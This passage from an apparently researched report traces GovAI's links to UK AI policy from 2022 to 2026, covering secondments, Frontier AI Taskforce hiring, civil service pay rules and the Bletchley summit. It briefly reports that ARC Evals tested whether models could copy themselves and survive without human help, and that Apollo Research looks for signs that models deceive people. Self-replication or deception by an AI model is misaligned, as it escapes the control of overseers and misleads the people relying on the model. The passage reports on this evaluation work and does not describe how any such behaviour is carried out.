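Ministers may also have needed little persuading. Johnson, who was still Prime Minister when the strategy came out, had told the UN General Assembly in 2019 that AI might bring helpful household robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future".

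CLTR, CSER and Ord probably influenced the passage, though nobody has shown which of them mattered most. The case for GovAI's influence is weaker because that year it was separating from the university, it had no policy team, and Anderljung's secondment was still months away. *Future Proof*'s Oxford connection comes through Ord and FHI rather than GovAI.

### What was in place by spring 2023

Political turmoil interrupted whatever progress the secondees had made. Johnson resigned in the summer of 2022, his successor Liz Truss lasted 49 days, and Rishi Sunak took over that autumn. Sunak's government published its white paper on AI regulation in March 2023. It kept the principle of regulating uses and acknowledged that foundation models might need attention, but called specific rules for them premature. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) described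 the plan as a continuation of the sector-led approach. A year after Anderljung's secondment, official policy still differed greatly from GovAI's.

The contacts had lasted better. People at GovAI, CLTR and CSER knew one another, signed submissions together and had former colleagues or acquaintances in several departments. The groups have since become closer, and GovAI now has Ó hÉigeartaigh on its board and lists Whittlestone as an affiliate.

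They also shared a vocabulary. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a set of notes that a British policy professional drafted in 2019, borrows the idea of "transformative AI" from a research agenda by GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe. The notes also recommend more secondments between government and universities. By 2022 GovAI and its allies were using terms such as structured access and tiered access in the same way, which would have made it easier for them to work together when the government asked for help. Examples of officials using the same terms before 2023 are much harder to find.

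The government still lacked technical staff, despite plenty of warning. In 2021 it had promised to examine its own expertise. In September 2022 the AI Council (2022) said that ministers must make sure regulators had the knowledge to deal with AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, also found that regulators lacked this knowledge. Yet in June 2023 DSIT had only one researcher with frontier AI experience.

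The 2022 secondments were not designed to fill that gap. Anderljung had studied the history and philosophy of science, and Schuett had studied law. Heim had a background in computer engineering, but he contributed to the compute review through a written submission. When GovAI lent more people to DSIT in 2023, it already had contacts and some experience of such loans.

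## How the Taskforce hired its first researchers

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher. By 30 October, he reported, the Taskforce's research team had a combined 150 years of experience. His two progress reports, published about seven weeks apart, remain the main public record of who joined. Of the recruits they name, only Jade Leung is known to have held a post at GovAI, and she appears only in the second report.

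### Rajkumar, Hogarth and an open call

Michelle Donelan had recruited that one researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, in April. He had a background in machine learning and had paused a PhD at Cambridge. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, he had done AI research at Mila, an institute in Montréal, and written software for start-ups in San Francisco. At DSIT he was senior policy adviser to the Secretary of State, so he probably spent more time advising ministers than doing research. He later became a visiting fellow at the Initiative, which is part of the University of Oxford but separate from GovAI.

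Rajkumar's start date is a little uncertain. When he left in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years creating the Institute, the summit and other projects. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* also gives two years, including time with DSIT's predecessor. Hogarth gives a start date of April 2023, 16 months before Rajkumar's departure. Rajkumar may have advised the older department before joining DSIT, in which case ministers had some technical advice on frontier AI earlier than Hogarth's account suggests.

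Career officials did much of the early organising. Sam Cannicott led the Office for AI, and the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott* reports that his team was working to set up the newly announced Taskforce. Nate Burnikell was the Taskforce's head of safety. His UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists earlier work on the Homes for Ukraine scheme, supply chains and the response to COVID-19.

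Hogarth knew the AI industry far better than he knew Whitehall. The UK government introduced him as the founder of the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and as co-author of an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He had also invested in more than 50 AI companies, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023). He agreed to give up his stakes in those building foundation models, and he took no salary. In April he had warned in the *Financial Times* that the race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy humanity, so researchers worried about AI safety had reason to think he would take them seriously.

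Hogarth began recruiting publicly on Twitter, where he asked AI specialists and safety researchers to say through an online form how they could help. *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone with no connection to him, repeated the appeal. GovAI had announced its relaunch on the same forum, so people at GovAI very likely saw the post. But anyone could see it, and candidates could use the form without an introduction from GovAI or anybody else.

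When the government announced the first appointments, BusinessCloud reported that hundreds of people had applied by early September. There are no published figures for how many of the people hired came through the form and how many Hogarth or his colleagues approached directly.

### The first 11 weeks

In its first report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that Ollie Ilott had become its director. Ilott had previously run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Before that he had led teams working on Brexit and, in the first year of the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, his official UK government biography, adds that he began as a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank. Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, who came from venture capital and joked that he was still learning to speak "civil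 service", praised Ilott's ability to recruit and build teams.

According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement from later that month, the researchers would sit alongside a separate team of civil servants overseen by a senior DSIT official. This division matters for counting GovAI's contribution because the progress reports contain a good deal about the research team and very little about the officials.

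Hogarth named two academics to lead the research. Yarin Gal, the Oxford machine-learning professor, became research director. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, ran a group working on deep learning and AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). He would help plan the research programme before the summit, in a role BusinessCloud described as consultative.

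The report does not name the other researchers and lists only some of their previous workplaces: DeepMind, Microsoft, two American AI safety nonprofits (Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety), and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It refers to people "with experience from" these places, which could mean anything from an internship to a senior job.

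Hogarth also introduced an advisory board of seven. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, had shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Paul Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center. Anne Keast-Butler was the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, Matt Collins was a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren was the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had co-founded the investment firm Entrepreneur First and was one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit.

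The report names no GovAI alumnus among the researchers, and its biographies of the board members do not mention a GovAI post. This is fairly good evidence that the senior members of the first research team did not come from GovAI, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because Hogarth's list of workplaces was not meant to be complete. He was also using the report to attract more machine-learning researchers, so he had much more reason to mention DeepMind than a policy think tank.

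### The seven weeks to the second report

In September, Hogarth told TIME that lower salaries had not put off many strong researchers, and that a community of them had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. But in its second report, in October, the Frontier AI Taskforce called persuading leading AI researchers to join the government the hardest challenge it had faced. Hogarth may have been promoting the Taskforce in the interview, but the two statements could both be true if the keenest researchers had joined first and the next group needed more persuasion.

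The second report introduced two people by name. One was Jade Leung, whom Hogarth described as the former leader of OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI. He recommended her Oxford doctoral thesis to readers with "energy to spare" but did not mention GovAI, where she had been head of research and partnerships for almost three years, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to prime minister* (2025). She left GovAI for OpenAI in 2021, and the Taskforce hired her from there two years later.

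The other was Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, who had led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics. She had also led a large exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference that summer in which members of the public tried to make AI models misbehave. Her job at the Taskforce was to help develop its work on safety infrastructure and on AI's effects on society.

Hogarth was still advertising for engineers. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quoted two notices the Taskforce had posted on LinkedIn. A senior research engineer would need excellent knowledge of how to train, adapt, prompt or test the latest AI models, and a senior software engineer would need substantial experience of building secure systems for growing numbers of users. The Taskforce also wanted research engineers who cared about the long-term implications of their work. Many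 GovAI fellows would have met that requirement, but a typical fellow with a policy background could not have done either job.

Personal networks also helped the Taskforce recruit. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote that AI researchers there had, without the Taskforce's knowledge, been urging their contacts to join it. Those researchers may have included former GovAI staff who had moved to AI companies, but Hogarth gave no names.

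### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured the Taskforce's progress by adding up the team's years of frontier AI research experience, and he promised to hold himself accountable for the total. In June it was three years, all of them Rajkumar's. It was over 50 by 7 September and 150 by 30 October. The second report described this last rise as a tripling of the research team's capacity.

Neither report says how many researchers there were, and the totals are compatible with teams of very different sizes.

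| Average experience per person | Team size for 50 years | Team size for 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | about 17 | 50 |
| 5 years | 10 | 30 |
| 10 years | 5 | 15 |

The Institute had just over 30 technical researchers the following spring. It had kept hiring since October, so the October team probably had fewer than 30 members and averaged more than five years' experience.

Hogarth did not define a year of frontier experience either. It is unclear whether a doctorate in machine learning counted, or whether Krueger's years did, since he was only advising until the summit. Gal might have added a decade or more to the total while still working for Oxford. The measure did not reflect how many days a week people worked or how long they would stay. It would also rise without any hiring, because a team of 30 gains 30 years of experience every year. That hardly affected the 2023 figures, but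 it would have made the measure useless before long. The AI Safety Institute later reported the number of its technical staff instead.

The measure also leaves out most of what GovAI could have contributed. A former fellow who had spent two years studying AI regulation would presumably have added nothing to the total, and neither would Ilott or Burnikell. Leung's years at OpenAI might have counted, although she worked on governance there. Hogarth had good reason to count technical experience, since DSIT lacked that most. But the rise from 3 to 150 doesn't show how many GovAI alumni the Taskforce had in policy jobs.

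### Appointments outside open competition

British civil servants normally get their jobs on merit after a fair and open competition, as the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, can allow exceptions. Its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments, secondments and the hiring of people with highly specialist skills.

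Departments can make most of these appointments themselves, usually for up to two years. They need the Commission's approval when a post is at or above Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, typically director level, or pays at least that band's minimum salary. The salary rule matters for AI hiring because an engineer who manages nobody can earn as much as a director.

Exceptions are fairly common. In the year to March 2024, departments used them for 6,977 of the civil service's 98,328 appointments, or about 7 per cent. Any department with a short-term need could use them, so the Taskforce didn't need a special law or new power to hire quickly. Hogarth wrote that it followed the same rules as the rest of government. No public list of the Taskforce's 2023 appointments shows which researchers it hired this way, but temporary appointments and secondments seem the most likely routes.

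The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, later gave the Institute more freedom in hiring. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Institute approached it in 2024 because AI companies normally took only a week to get a candidate from application to first day at work. DSIT argued that the Institute had an urgent goal and needed skills the government lacked. The Commission agreed to try "class approvals", which let a department make several appointments under agreed conditions before it knows whom it will choose. The conditions covered the types of role and the use of technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission first allowed a small number of these appointments and, after monitoring them, allowed more.

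This arrangement cannot explain the hiring of 2023, because it began a year later. The Commission also had an interest in presenting the arrangement as a success, and did not say how long the Institute's appointments took. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), two outside commentators, credit the Institute with bringing top technical talent into government in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but they rely on the Commission's own article for the point.

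The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 of the Institute's later appointments, all temporary and for 24 months. They include the heads of testing and alignment, several software engineers and a chief information security officer. The list also includes Shahar Avin, who had co-written the Cambridge evidence to the Future of Compute Review. At least one of the small group that advised the government in 2022 therefore joined the Institute this way, though he came from Cambridge rather than GovAI.

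More junior staff are much harder to trace. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) disclosed 13 appointments by exception in July 2024 and three in August in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. It said that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff for the Institute. A second reply, the UK government's *Response*, lists posts from that summer but withholds the names of everyone below the senior civil service. One post is for an AI policy manager on secondment, the sort of job a GovAI scholar might do. Because these names are withheld, official records are unlikely ever to show how many GovAI alumni passed through DSIT.

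### Fixed terms, loans and the pay allowance

The clearest evidence on pay comes from job adverts that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published for the Institute in 2024. DSIT's *UX Engineer* offered a designer of software interfaces between £85,000 and £115,000 on a contract of 12 to 24 months. The advert labelled the job "Temporary (not fair and open)", and existing civil servants could take it only on loan from their departments. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* offered up to £135,000 for 18 to 24 months.

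DSIT reached these figures by adding an allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, calls this a "technical talent allowance" and says staff receive it as part of their normal pay and can spend it as they like. The institute's 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager AISI*, still included the allowance.

| Post | Base salary | Allowance | Advertised total |
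|---|---|---|---|
| UX engineer, 2024 | £42,495–£55,805 | £42,505–£54,781 | £85,000–£115,000 |
| Senior software engineer, 2024 | £35,720–£68,770 | £29,280–£66,230 | £65,000–£135,000 |
| Technical programme manager (top level), 2026 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |

For the UX engineer role, the highest base salary and highest allowance add up to about £4,400 less than the advertised maximum, and the advert does not explain the difference.

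At the bottom of the UX engineer's range, the allowance doubles the salary from £42,495 to £85,000, but the employer's pension contribution depends only on the base salary. DSIT would contribute £11,473 a year, which is 27 per cent of £42,495, compared with £22,950 if the full £85,000 counted.

These salaries were very good for the public sector but low for AI. The same jobs website listed a senior software developer's post in the courts service at £54,358 to £66,670. TIME reported in 2023 that leading machine-learning researchers could earn several million dollars a year, and according to Perrigo's *Jade Leung* (2024), Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI. In May 2026 the maximum salary at the Institute was £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some staff there described their time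 in government as a "tour of duty". A two-year contract suits people who see the job that way, since they can return to industry afterwards.

It is unclear how much of this pay system existed in summer 2023. Hogarth admitted that October that the Taskforce could not compete with companies on pay, but published no salaries.

The careers page mentions the allowance only for technical jobs, so a policy specialist from GovAI would probably have received an ordinary civil service salary. The Institute can now hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but its other staff must meet the civil service's usual nationality requirements. In 2024 it could not sponsor visas even for senior software engineers. It still invited people who did not meet the nationality rules to apply, because it might be able to take them on secondment from their employer or another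 organisation. If the Taskforce took a similar approach in 2023, secondment would have been useful to GovAI, which recruits internationally.

### Part-time professors and outside organisations

The Taskforce did not require all its experts to become full-time officials. Gal kept his Oxford post, and Krueger was a consultant. The government has not said how many days a week either worked. In its advert for a UX engineer a year later, the Institute asked for at least four days a week for at least 12 months, so the Taskforce seems to have been more flexible with senior academics than the Institute was with its engineers.

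The Taskforce could also use other organisations' staff. By the end of October it had 11 partners, though the word covered several kinds of arrangement. Divya Siddarth came on secondment with Saffron Huang, her co-founder at the Collective Intelligence Project. The Taskforce planned to work closely with ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and survive without human help. The first report said only that the Taskforce would be "engaging with" the team at Redwood Research.

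Most of the others brought technical skills that the Taskforce would have taken months to build. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex, led the work at Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company. Researchers at RAND worked on evaluating extreme risks, and the Center for AI Safety helped the Taskforce reach other scientists. In October the Taskforce signed contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) says they would examine how AI could improve human abilities in specialised fields. The last two partners were Apollo Research, which looks for signs that AI models might deceive people, and OpenMined, which builds tools that let researchers study models and data they do not control.

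These partnerships make it harder to judge how quickly the government built its own expertise. Researchers at a partner could start work without going through civil service recruitment, but the government would lose access to their knowledge if the contract ended. The second report does not always distinguish between the research team and its partners. For instance, it says that the team "and partners" had published hundreds of papers, without saying how many were by people in the team.

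GovAI is not among the 11 partners, although it says it seconded staff to DSIT that year. The only secondees Hogarth named were Siddarth and Huang. GovAI's staff may have worked for the Taskforce without being mentioned, but they seem more likely to have held policy jobs elsewhere in DSIT, which had a separate team preparing for the summit.

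## Who prepared the Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023, and it opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Two people from outside DSIT led the preparations, while the department's permanent officials did much of the policy work. GovAI advised the government and lent DSIT some staff. Ben Clifford is the GovAI contributor whose work is easiest to trace. He went on to manage the scientific report that governments agreed to at the summit.

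### The Prime Minister's two representatives

On 10 August, the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* introduced Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's representatives. Diplomats call such representatives sherpas because they do most of the negotiating before the leaders arrive.

Black had already served as Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20 and as a deputy national security adviser. In 2023 he was a career civil servant on leave as a fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. One of the summit team's leaders therefore had an Oxford affiliation, but the announcement mentions no connection to GovAI. Matt Clifford came from the private sector, which is very rare for this kind of diplomatic job. He ran Entrepreneur First and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious science.

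The organisers had little time. On the day of the announcement, the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) noted that the summit had no final date or guest list. It was also unclear who in government was in charge, what the summit should produce and whether China could come. Many people doubted that it would happen on schedule.

The best account of what followed is the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken on 8 November, six days after the summit ended. The witnesses were Matt Clifford and Emran Mian, the DSIT director general for digital technologies and telecoms. Clifford said he and Black had been "hauled in from outside". He had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier and would leave that Friday. Formal talks with other countries and AI companies began in the first week of September, which left about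 eight weeks for most of the diplomacy.

In those weeks the British team spoke to the White House and the US Department of Commerce, at first weekly and then daily. It also spent a lot of time with the European Commission, and Clifford worked with the Chinese government. The team decided early that the first day would be broad and fully include China. The second day had two parallel sessions. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, and Sunak chaired the other, on testing AI models, for a smaller group of friendly governments and nine companies.

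Other people did the practical work, which was a good part of the preparation and didn't require expertise in AI. The Foreign Office's usual events agency designed and built the venue, including four large temporary structures, on six weeks' notice, according to IDENTITY's *AI Safety Summit*. Staff from FCDO Services, the Foreign Office's services arm, volunteered at the event, including the organisation's head of sustainability, who described the experience in *Scaling the summit*.

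### The officials who were already there

Matt Clifford told the committee that he had found an extraordinary amount of AI talent in DSIT when he arrived. After ten weeks of negotiations, he thought its officials were probably the best-qualified civil servants in the world on the international side of AI. He admitted to some bias, and as a departing colleague he was likely to be generous. Mian gave more concrete evidence of the department's experience, saying that the officials who set up the summit had already been handling AI discussions in the G7.

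Gabi Commatteo was one of the people who developed policy for the summit. According to her biography in Imperial College London's *Fellows*, she is a lawyer who specialised in AI during her master's degree and had worked on AI regulation in government since 2021. She had written important sections of the March 2023 white paper and led the consultation on it, which involved more than 400 organisations and individuals. After the summit, she led work on how Britain might regulate frontier AI, including who should be liable for harm. She has since moved to the medicines regulator.

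Hogarth's count of one frontier AI researcher in DSIT leaves out people like Commatteo, who had two years' experience of AI policy by the time of the summit, more than most people get from a GovAI fellowship.

Andy Corcoran, a career civil servant who had worked in defence, foreign policy and national security, helped to prepare both the Bletchley summit and the next one, in Seoul. In November 2024 he joined the Institute to run its partnerships with national security bodies. There is no sign that either he or Commatteo had been at GovAI. Their biographies are short and presumably self-written, but they give more detail about who did what at DSIT than anything GovAI has published about its secondees.

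### What the Taskforce did for the summit

The Taskforce supplied most of the science for the summit. Its researchers prepared the ten-minute demonstrations that opened the round-table discussions, covering misuse of AI, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. One demonstration showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to users whose messages suggested they were working class. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that much of the work had not been peer reviewed, and that the summit had been an important test of whether the new team could produce anything useful in time.

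Meanwhile the Taskforce was negotiating access to the companies' models. Matt Clifford called the agreements hugely complex, because they had to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and security. The government wanted to test each model in the form the public would use. It was not asking for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let someone run a full copy.

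The division of labour was not strict. Matt Clifford was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, and Mian said the government got to know Yoshua Bengio, who later agreed to chair the scientific report, through that board. This was one of the summit's more useful connections, and by Mian's account it came through Ian Hogarth's recruitment of advisers rather than through GovAI.

People from GovAI were better suited to the policy side of the summit, where officials needed briefings, draft agreements and someone to track what dozens of governments and companies wanted.

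### GovAI's memos and secondments

GovAI says its secondees gave DSIT "implementation capacity" in 2023. It also says that its memos and secondments allowed it to engage with Britain's international efforts, and that it gave remarks at the summit.

No public source gives the secondees' names, number, dates or projects. The phrase "implementation capacity" suggests that they helped carry out plans rather than advising, as senior experts, on what the plans should be. The reference to international work suggests that some of them helped with the summit, but GovAI does not say so. GovAI had few staff, so it probably lent DSIT no more than a handful.

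None of the staff biographies in the same annual report mentions a secondment to DSIT in 2023, although Markus Anderljung's includes the year and job title of his 2022 secondment to the Cabinet Office. The DSIT secondees may have left GovAI before it compiled the list, or may have described the work differently.

GovAI's memos to DSIT are equally hard to assess. GovAI lists seven pieces of policy advice between January 2023 and March 2024. Six were for American institutions, and the only British one was the joint response to the Future of Compute Review. GovAI therefore seems to have kept the memos private, so outsiders cannot tell what they recommended or whether officials followed them.

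GovAI was also one of many advisers. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations, Donelan thanked business leaders, civil society and academics for helping to shape the discussions. Mian mentioned events and discussions with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade association techUK, and work with the Alan Turing Institute. He said DSIT had also relied for technical expertise on a small set of organisations, some of them very small. He was more likely thinking of the Taskforce's technical partners than of GovAI, though GovAI was small enough to fit the description.

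Speaking at the summit is weak evidence of influence over it, and GovAI doesn't name its speaker or the session. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the nonprofit REAL ML, who said that most of the important decisions were opaque to civil society groups even when they were in the room. She also complained that most of those groups were American or British. GovAI may have had better access because it had lent staff to the department.

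### Ben Clifford and the scientific report

Ben Clifford, not to be confused with Matt Clifford, is the only GovAI scholar known by name to have worked with the government on the summit. He had studied philosophy at Warwick and worked in start-ups, sales and product management. GovAI's page *Ben Clifford* describes his focus as practical projects to strengthen AI safety. At GovAI he also wrote an explainer on preventing AI misuse.

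He may well have been one of the secondees, because he had experience of running projects, which "implementation capacity" seems to mean. But GovAI does not call his government work a secondment, or say when he did it or what it involved.

At the summit, the 28 countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. Matt Clifford told MPs that each country would nominate an expert to a panel, preferably an academic without large commercial interests. Bengio would convene the panel and set the agenda. A small secretariat in DSIT, whose members would not be academic experts in AI, would "physically type the report". They had about six months, because ministers wanted the report before the summit in South Korea.

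Ben Clifford was the project manager. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. GovAI says thirty countries were involved. The panel included Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Bengio, the writers and the panel deserve the credit for the science. Getting such a group to comment on the same text by a fixed date required an organiser, and Clifford, who had run a start-up, was a sensible choice.

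The full version followed in January 2025, according to the UK government's notice about the project, *International AI Safety Report*. Its list of contributors places Ben Clifford and Claire Dennis, who had both held posts at GovAI, in the secretariat at the AI Safety Institute. Others in the secretariat had no known GovAI connection, including Jonathan Barry, a Princeton University master's student whom the university's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* names as another project manager.

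The British institute still provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Contributors to that edition include Girish Sastry and Richard Moulange, who had both written papers with GovAI researchers. Co-writing papers makes them part of GovAI's wider circle but does not make them alumni.

Neither Ben Clifford nor Dennis gave up GovAI work for a civil service career. *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by Garfinkel, Anderljung, Ben Clifford and colleagues, called Bletchley largely a success. It recommended that the Korean summit publicise the scientific report's early findings and that governments keep updating the report, which Ben Clifford either already managed or soon would. Dennis helped to lead a more critical paper, written with Pouget and other colleagues. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* praised how much the report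 had achieved in a short time, but noted its narrow scope, limited set of participants and short mandate. In January 2025 Dennis and Ben Clifford were still writing for GovAI with colleagues about what the next summit should do, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*.

Ben Clifford is the clearest case of GovAI supplying people for something that began at Bletchley. Within about a year of the summit's announcement, he had moved from business, through a one-year post at GovAI, to managing an international report. The civil service has plenty of project managers, so the government could presumably have found another. Finding one at short notice who already knew the subject and the people in it would have been harder, so GovAI probably saved some time.

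### What Garfinkel and Heim wanted from the summit

On 10 July 2023, a month after Sunak's announcement, GovAI also published *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a list of possible goals by its director, Ben Garfinkel, and its computing specialist, Lennart Heim. The ideas came partly from a small workshop that GovAI had held without government involvement. The post was not a consensus statement from those who attended or an official GovAI position.

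It grouped the summit's possible results under six headings and argued separately for inviting China. The table compares these proposals with what happened.

| Proposal, July 2023 | Result of the summit | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A joint statement by governments, at least recognising extreme AI risks as a global priority | The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed and which mentions possible "catastrophic" harm | Close |
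| The beginnings of new international institutions | An expert panel and a shared scientific report, but no new permanent international body | Partial |
| Promotion of British policies, including model evaluation, licensing plans and guidance for AI companies | The launch of the Institute and a 42-point outline of good safety practice, but no licensing plan | Partial |
| Joint commitments by AI companies, for example on sharing information, safety spending or pausing development | Nine companies' agreement to government testing before release; several companies' safety policies | Partial |
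| Better understanding of AI risks and possible responses | Four Taskforce demonstrations and a great deal of press coverage | Hard to measure |
| Annual summits and further discussions | Plans for summits in South Korea in about six months and France in about a year | Close |
| China's participation | China attended and signed the declaration, but did not join the session on testing models | Close |

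This is a good score for a document written almost four months before the summit. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill wrote for the Institute for Government that the summit's results were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. Matt Clifford said much the same about the government's hopes in the summer.

Some of the matches are weaker than they look. The declaration created no legal obligations, and *On the UK Summit*, a commentary written soon afterwards, criticized it for neglecting the risk of human extinction. The companies' agreement on testing was also voluntary, and Matt Clifford acknowledged that they could abandon it the next day. Gill noted that television coverage had focused on driverless cars and possible cures for cancer, which probably did not promote the kind of public understanding the GovAI workshop had in mind.

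In GovAI's proposals for the later Korean summit, Garfinkel and colleagues recommended that companies explicitly commit to following and updating their safety policies, and that a working group investigate whether the world needed new international institutions. These proposals suggest that the Bletchley summit had produced neither such commitments nor such a group.

### Why the overlap says little about influence

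Several of the results predated the post. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI argued at their May meeting with Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance. A House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London in 2018, though mainly on the ethical use of AI. Company testing agreements also predated GovAI's list. Perrigo pointed out that the same three companies had promised in June to give the British government early or priority access to their models, and that Sunak did not explain how the November agreement differed. The November agreement did cover more companies and more governments.

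Other organisations wanted similar things. *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, by a member of the think tank CLTR, describes months of conversations inside and outside government about the summit's aims. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* called first for a common understanding of how severe the risks were. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the government's definition of safety was too narrow, but it too regarded testing before release as essential to any credible system. If officials heard the same suggestion from four or five groups, it makes little sense to credit one of them with the result.

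Garfinkel and Heim's list was also so broad that it would have been difficult to plan a summit on AI safety that did not overlap with it. International summits usually end with a joint statement and often with a promise to meet again, and a host government can be expected to show off its own policies. Four of the five objectives the UK government published on 4 September had at least a rough counterpart in the GovAI post: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for further cooperation, safety measures for companies, and joint research. The fifth, a display of what AI could do for the public good, did not.

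The proposals that succeeded were mostly ones that many other people were also making. The unusual proposals are a better test, because the government would have been less likely to think of them without help. Garfinkel and Heim suggested that companies might agree to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety, or to pause development if a model produced certain worrying test results. They also mentioned a licensing regime as something Britain might present to the world. None of these was among the joint agreements the government announced, and Mian told MPs a week later that the government had no current plans for AI legislation.

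Several participants in the GovAI workshop thought that the summit might be the only chance to bring China into serious talks on AI, because the G7 and the OECD would exclude it. They also thought that China would be more willing to accept rules it had helped to write. One participant objected that China's presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller side meetings could partly solve this problem, and the government did hold a separate session without China.

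The government had its own reasons for both decisions, despite the striking resemblance. Ritchie and colleagues report that Sunak's team considered an agreement without China much less meaningful, despite opposition from some Conservatives. Matt Clifford told the committee that China was excluded from the testing session because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and Britain did not cooperate with China on security. Black, an experienced diplomat, could have thought of holding a private meeting with allies without reading a blog post.

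GovAI may still have had some influence. The post appeared eight weeks before the government set its objectives, when the summit's organisers had few detailed plans. GovAI was also writing to officials privately and had people working in the department that year. Its advice probably helped officials sort through the options, and it may have strengthened the case for inviting China. If so, the private memos and the secondees probably mattered more than the public list. DSIT presumably still has the memos, and one that recommended an unusual idea shortly before ministers adopted it would be much better evidence than anything now available.

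## Jade Leung and the leadership of the AI Safety Institute

Jade Leung rose higher in the British government than any other known GovAI alumnus, and much more is on the public record about her than about GovAI's secondees. She joined the Taskforce in October 2023, became the Institute's chief technology officer in spring 2024, and was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI from August 2025 to September 2026. The Institute's other leaders came mainly from the civil service, AI companies and university science, and none is known to have held a post at GovAI.

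### From civil engineering to GovAI

According to MDWiki's *Jade Leung (engineer)*, Leung took a first-class degree in civil engineering in 2015 and in 2016 won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for postgraduate study at Oxford. A wiki is not an ideal source, but this one cites the University of Auckland's register of graduates, and BusinessCloud lists Auckland, Cambridge and Oxford among her universities.

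At Oxford, Leung switched to international relations. She helped found GovAI while working on her doctorate and, according to BusinessCloud, was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020. In a public talk in Cambridge in February 2019, *Who do we want to control human-level AI?*, she asked whether people would rather such a system were controlled by the American government, Google, the Chinese government or Baidu.

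It is unclear how Leung divided her time at GovAI. But the centre was small and relied on people employed by other institutions, so her job must have involved much recruiting and persuading. That experience would have been useful at the Taskforce, which also began with few staff and many outside partners.

### The argument of Leung's thesis

In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) tried to predict the politics of AI from the history of three older technologies. She classed AI as a "strategic general purpose technology", meaning one with many uses that could produce vast economic value and substantially affect national security. States, firms and researchers all want some control over such a technology. She argued mainly that their struggle for control follows a pattern as the technology matures.

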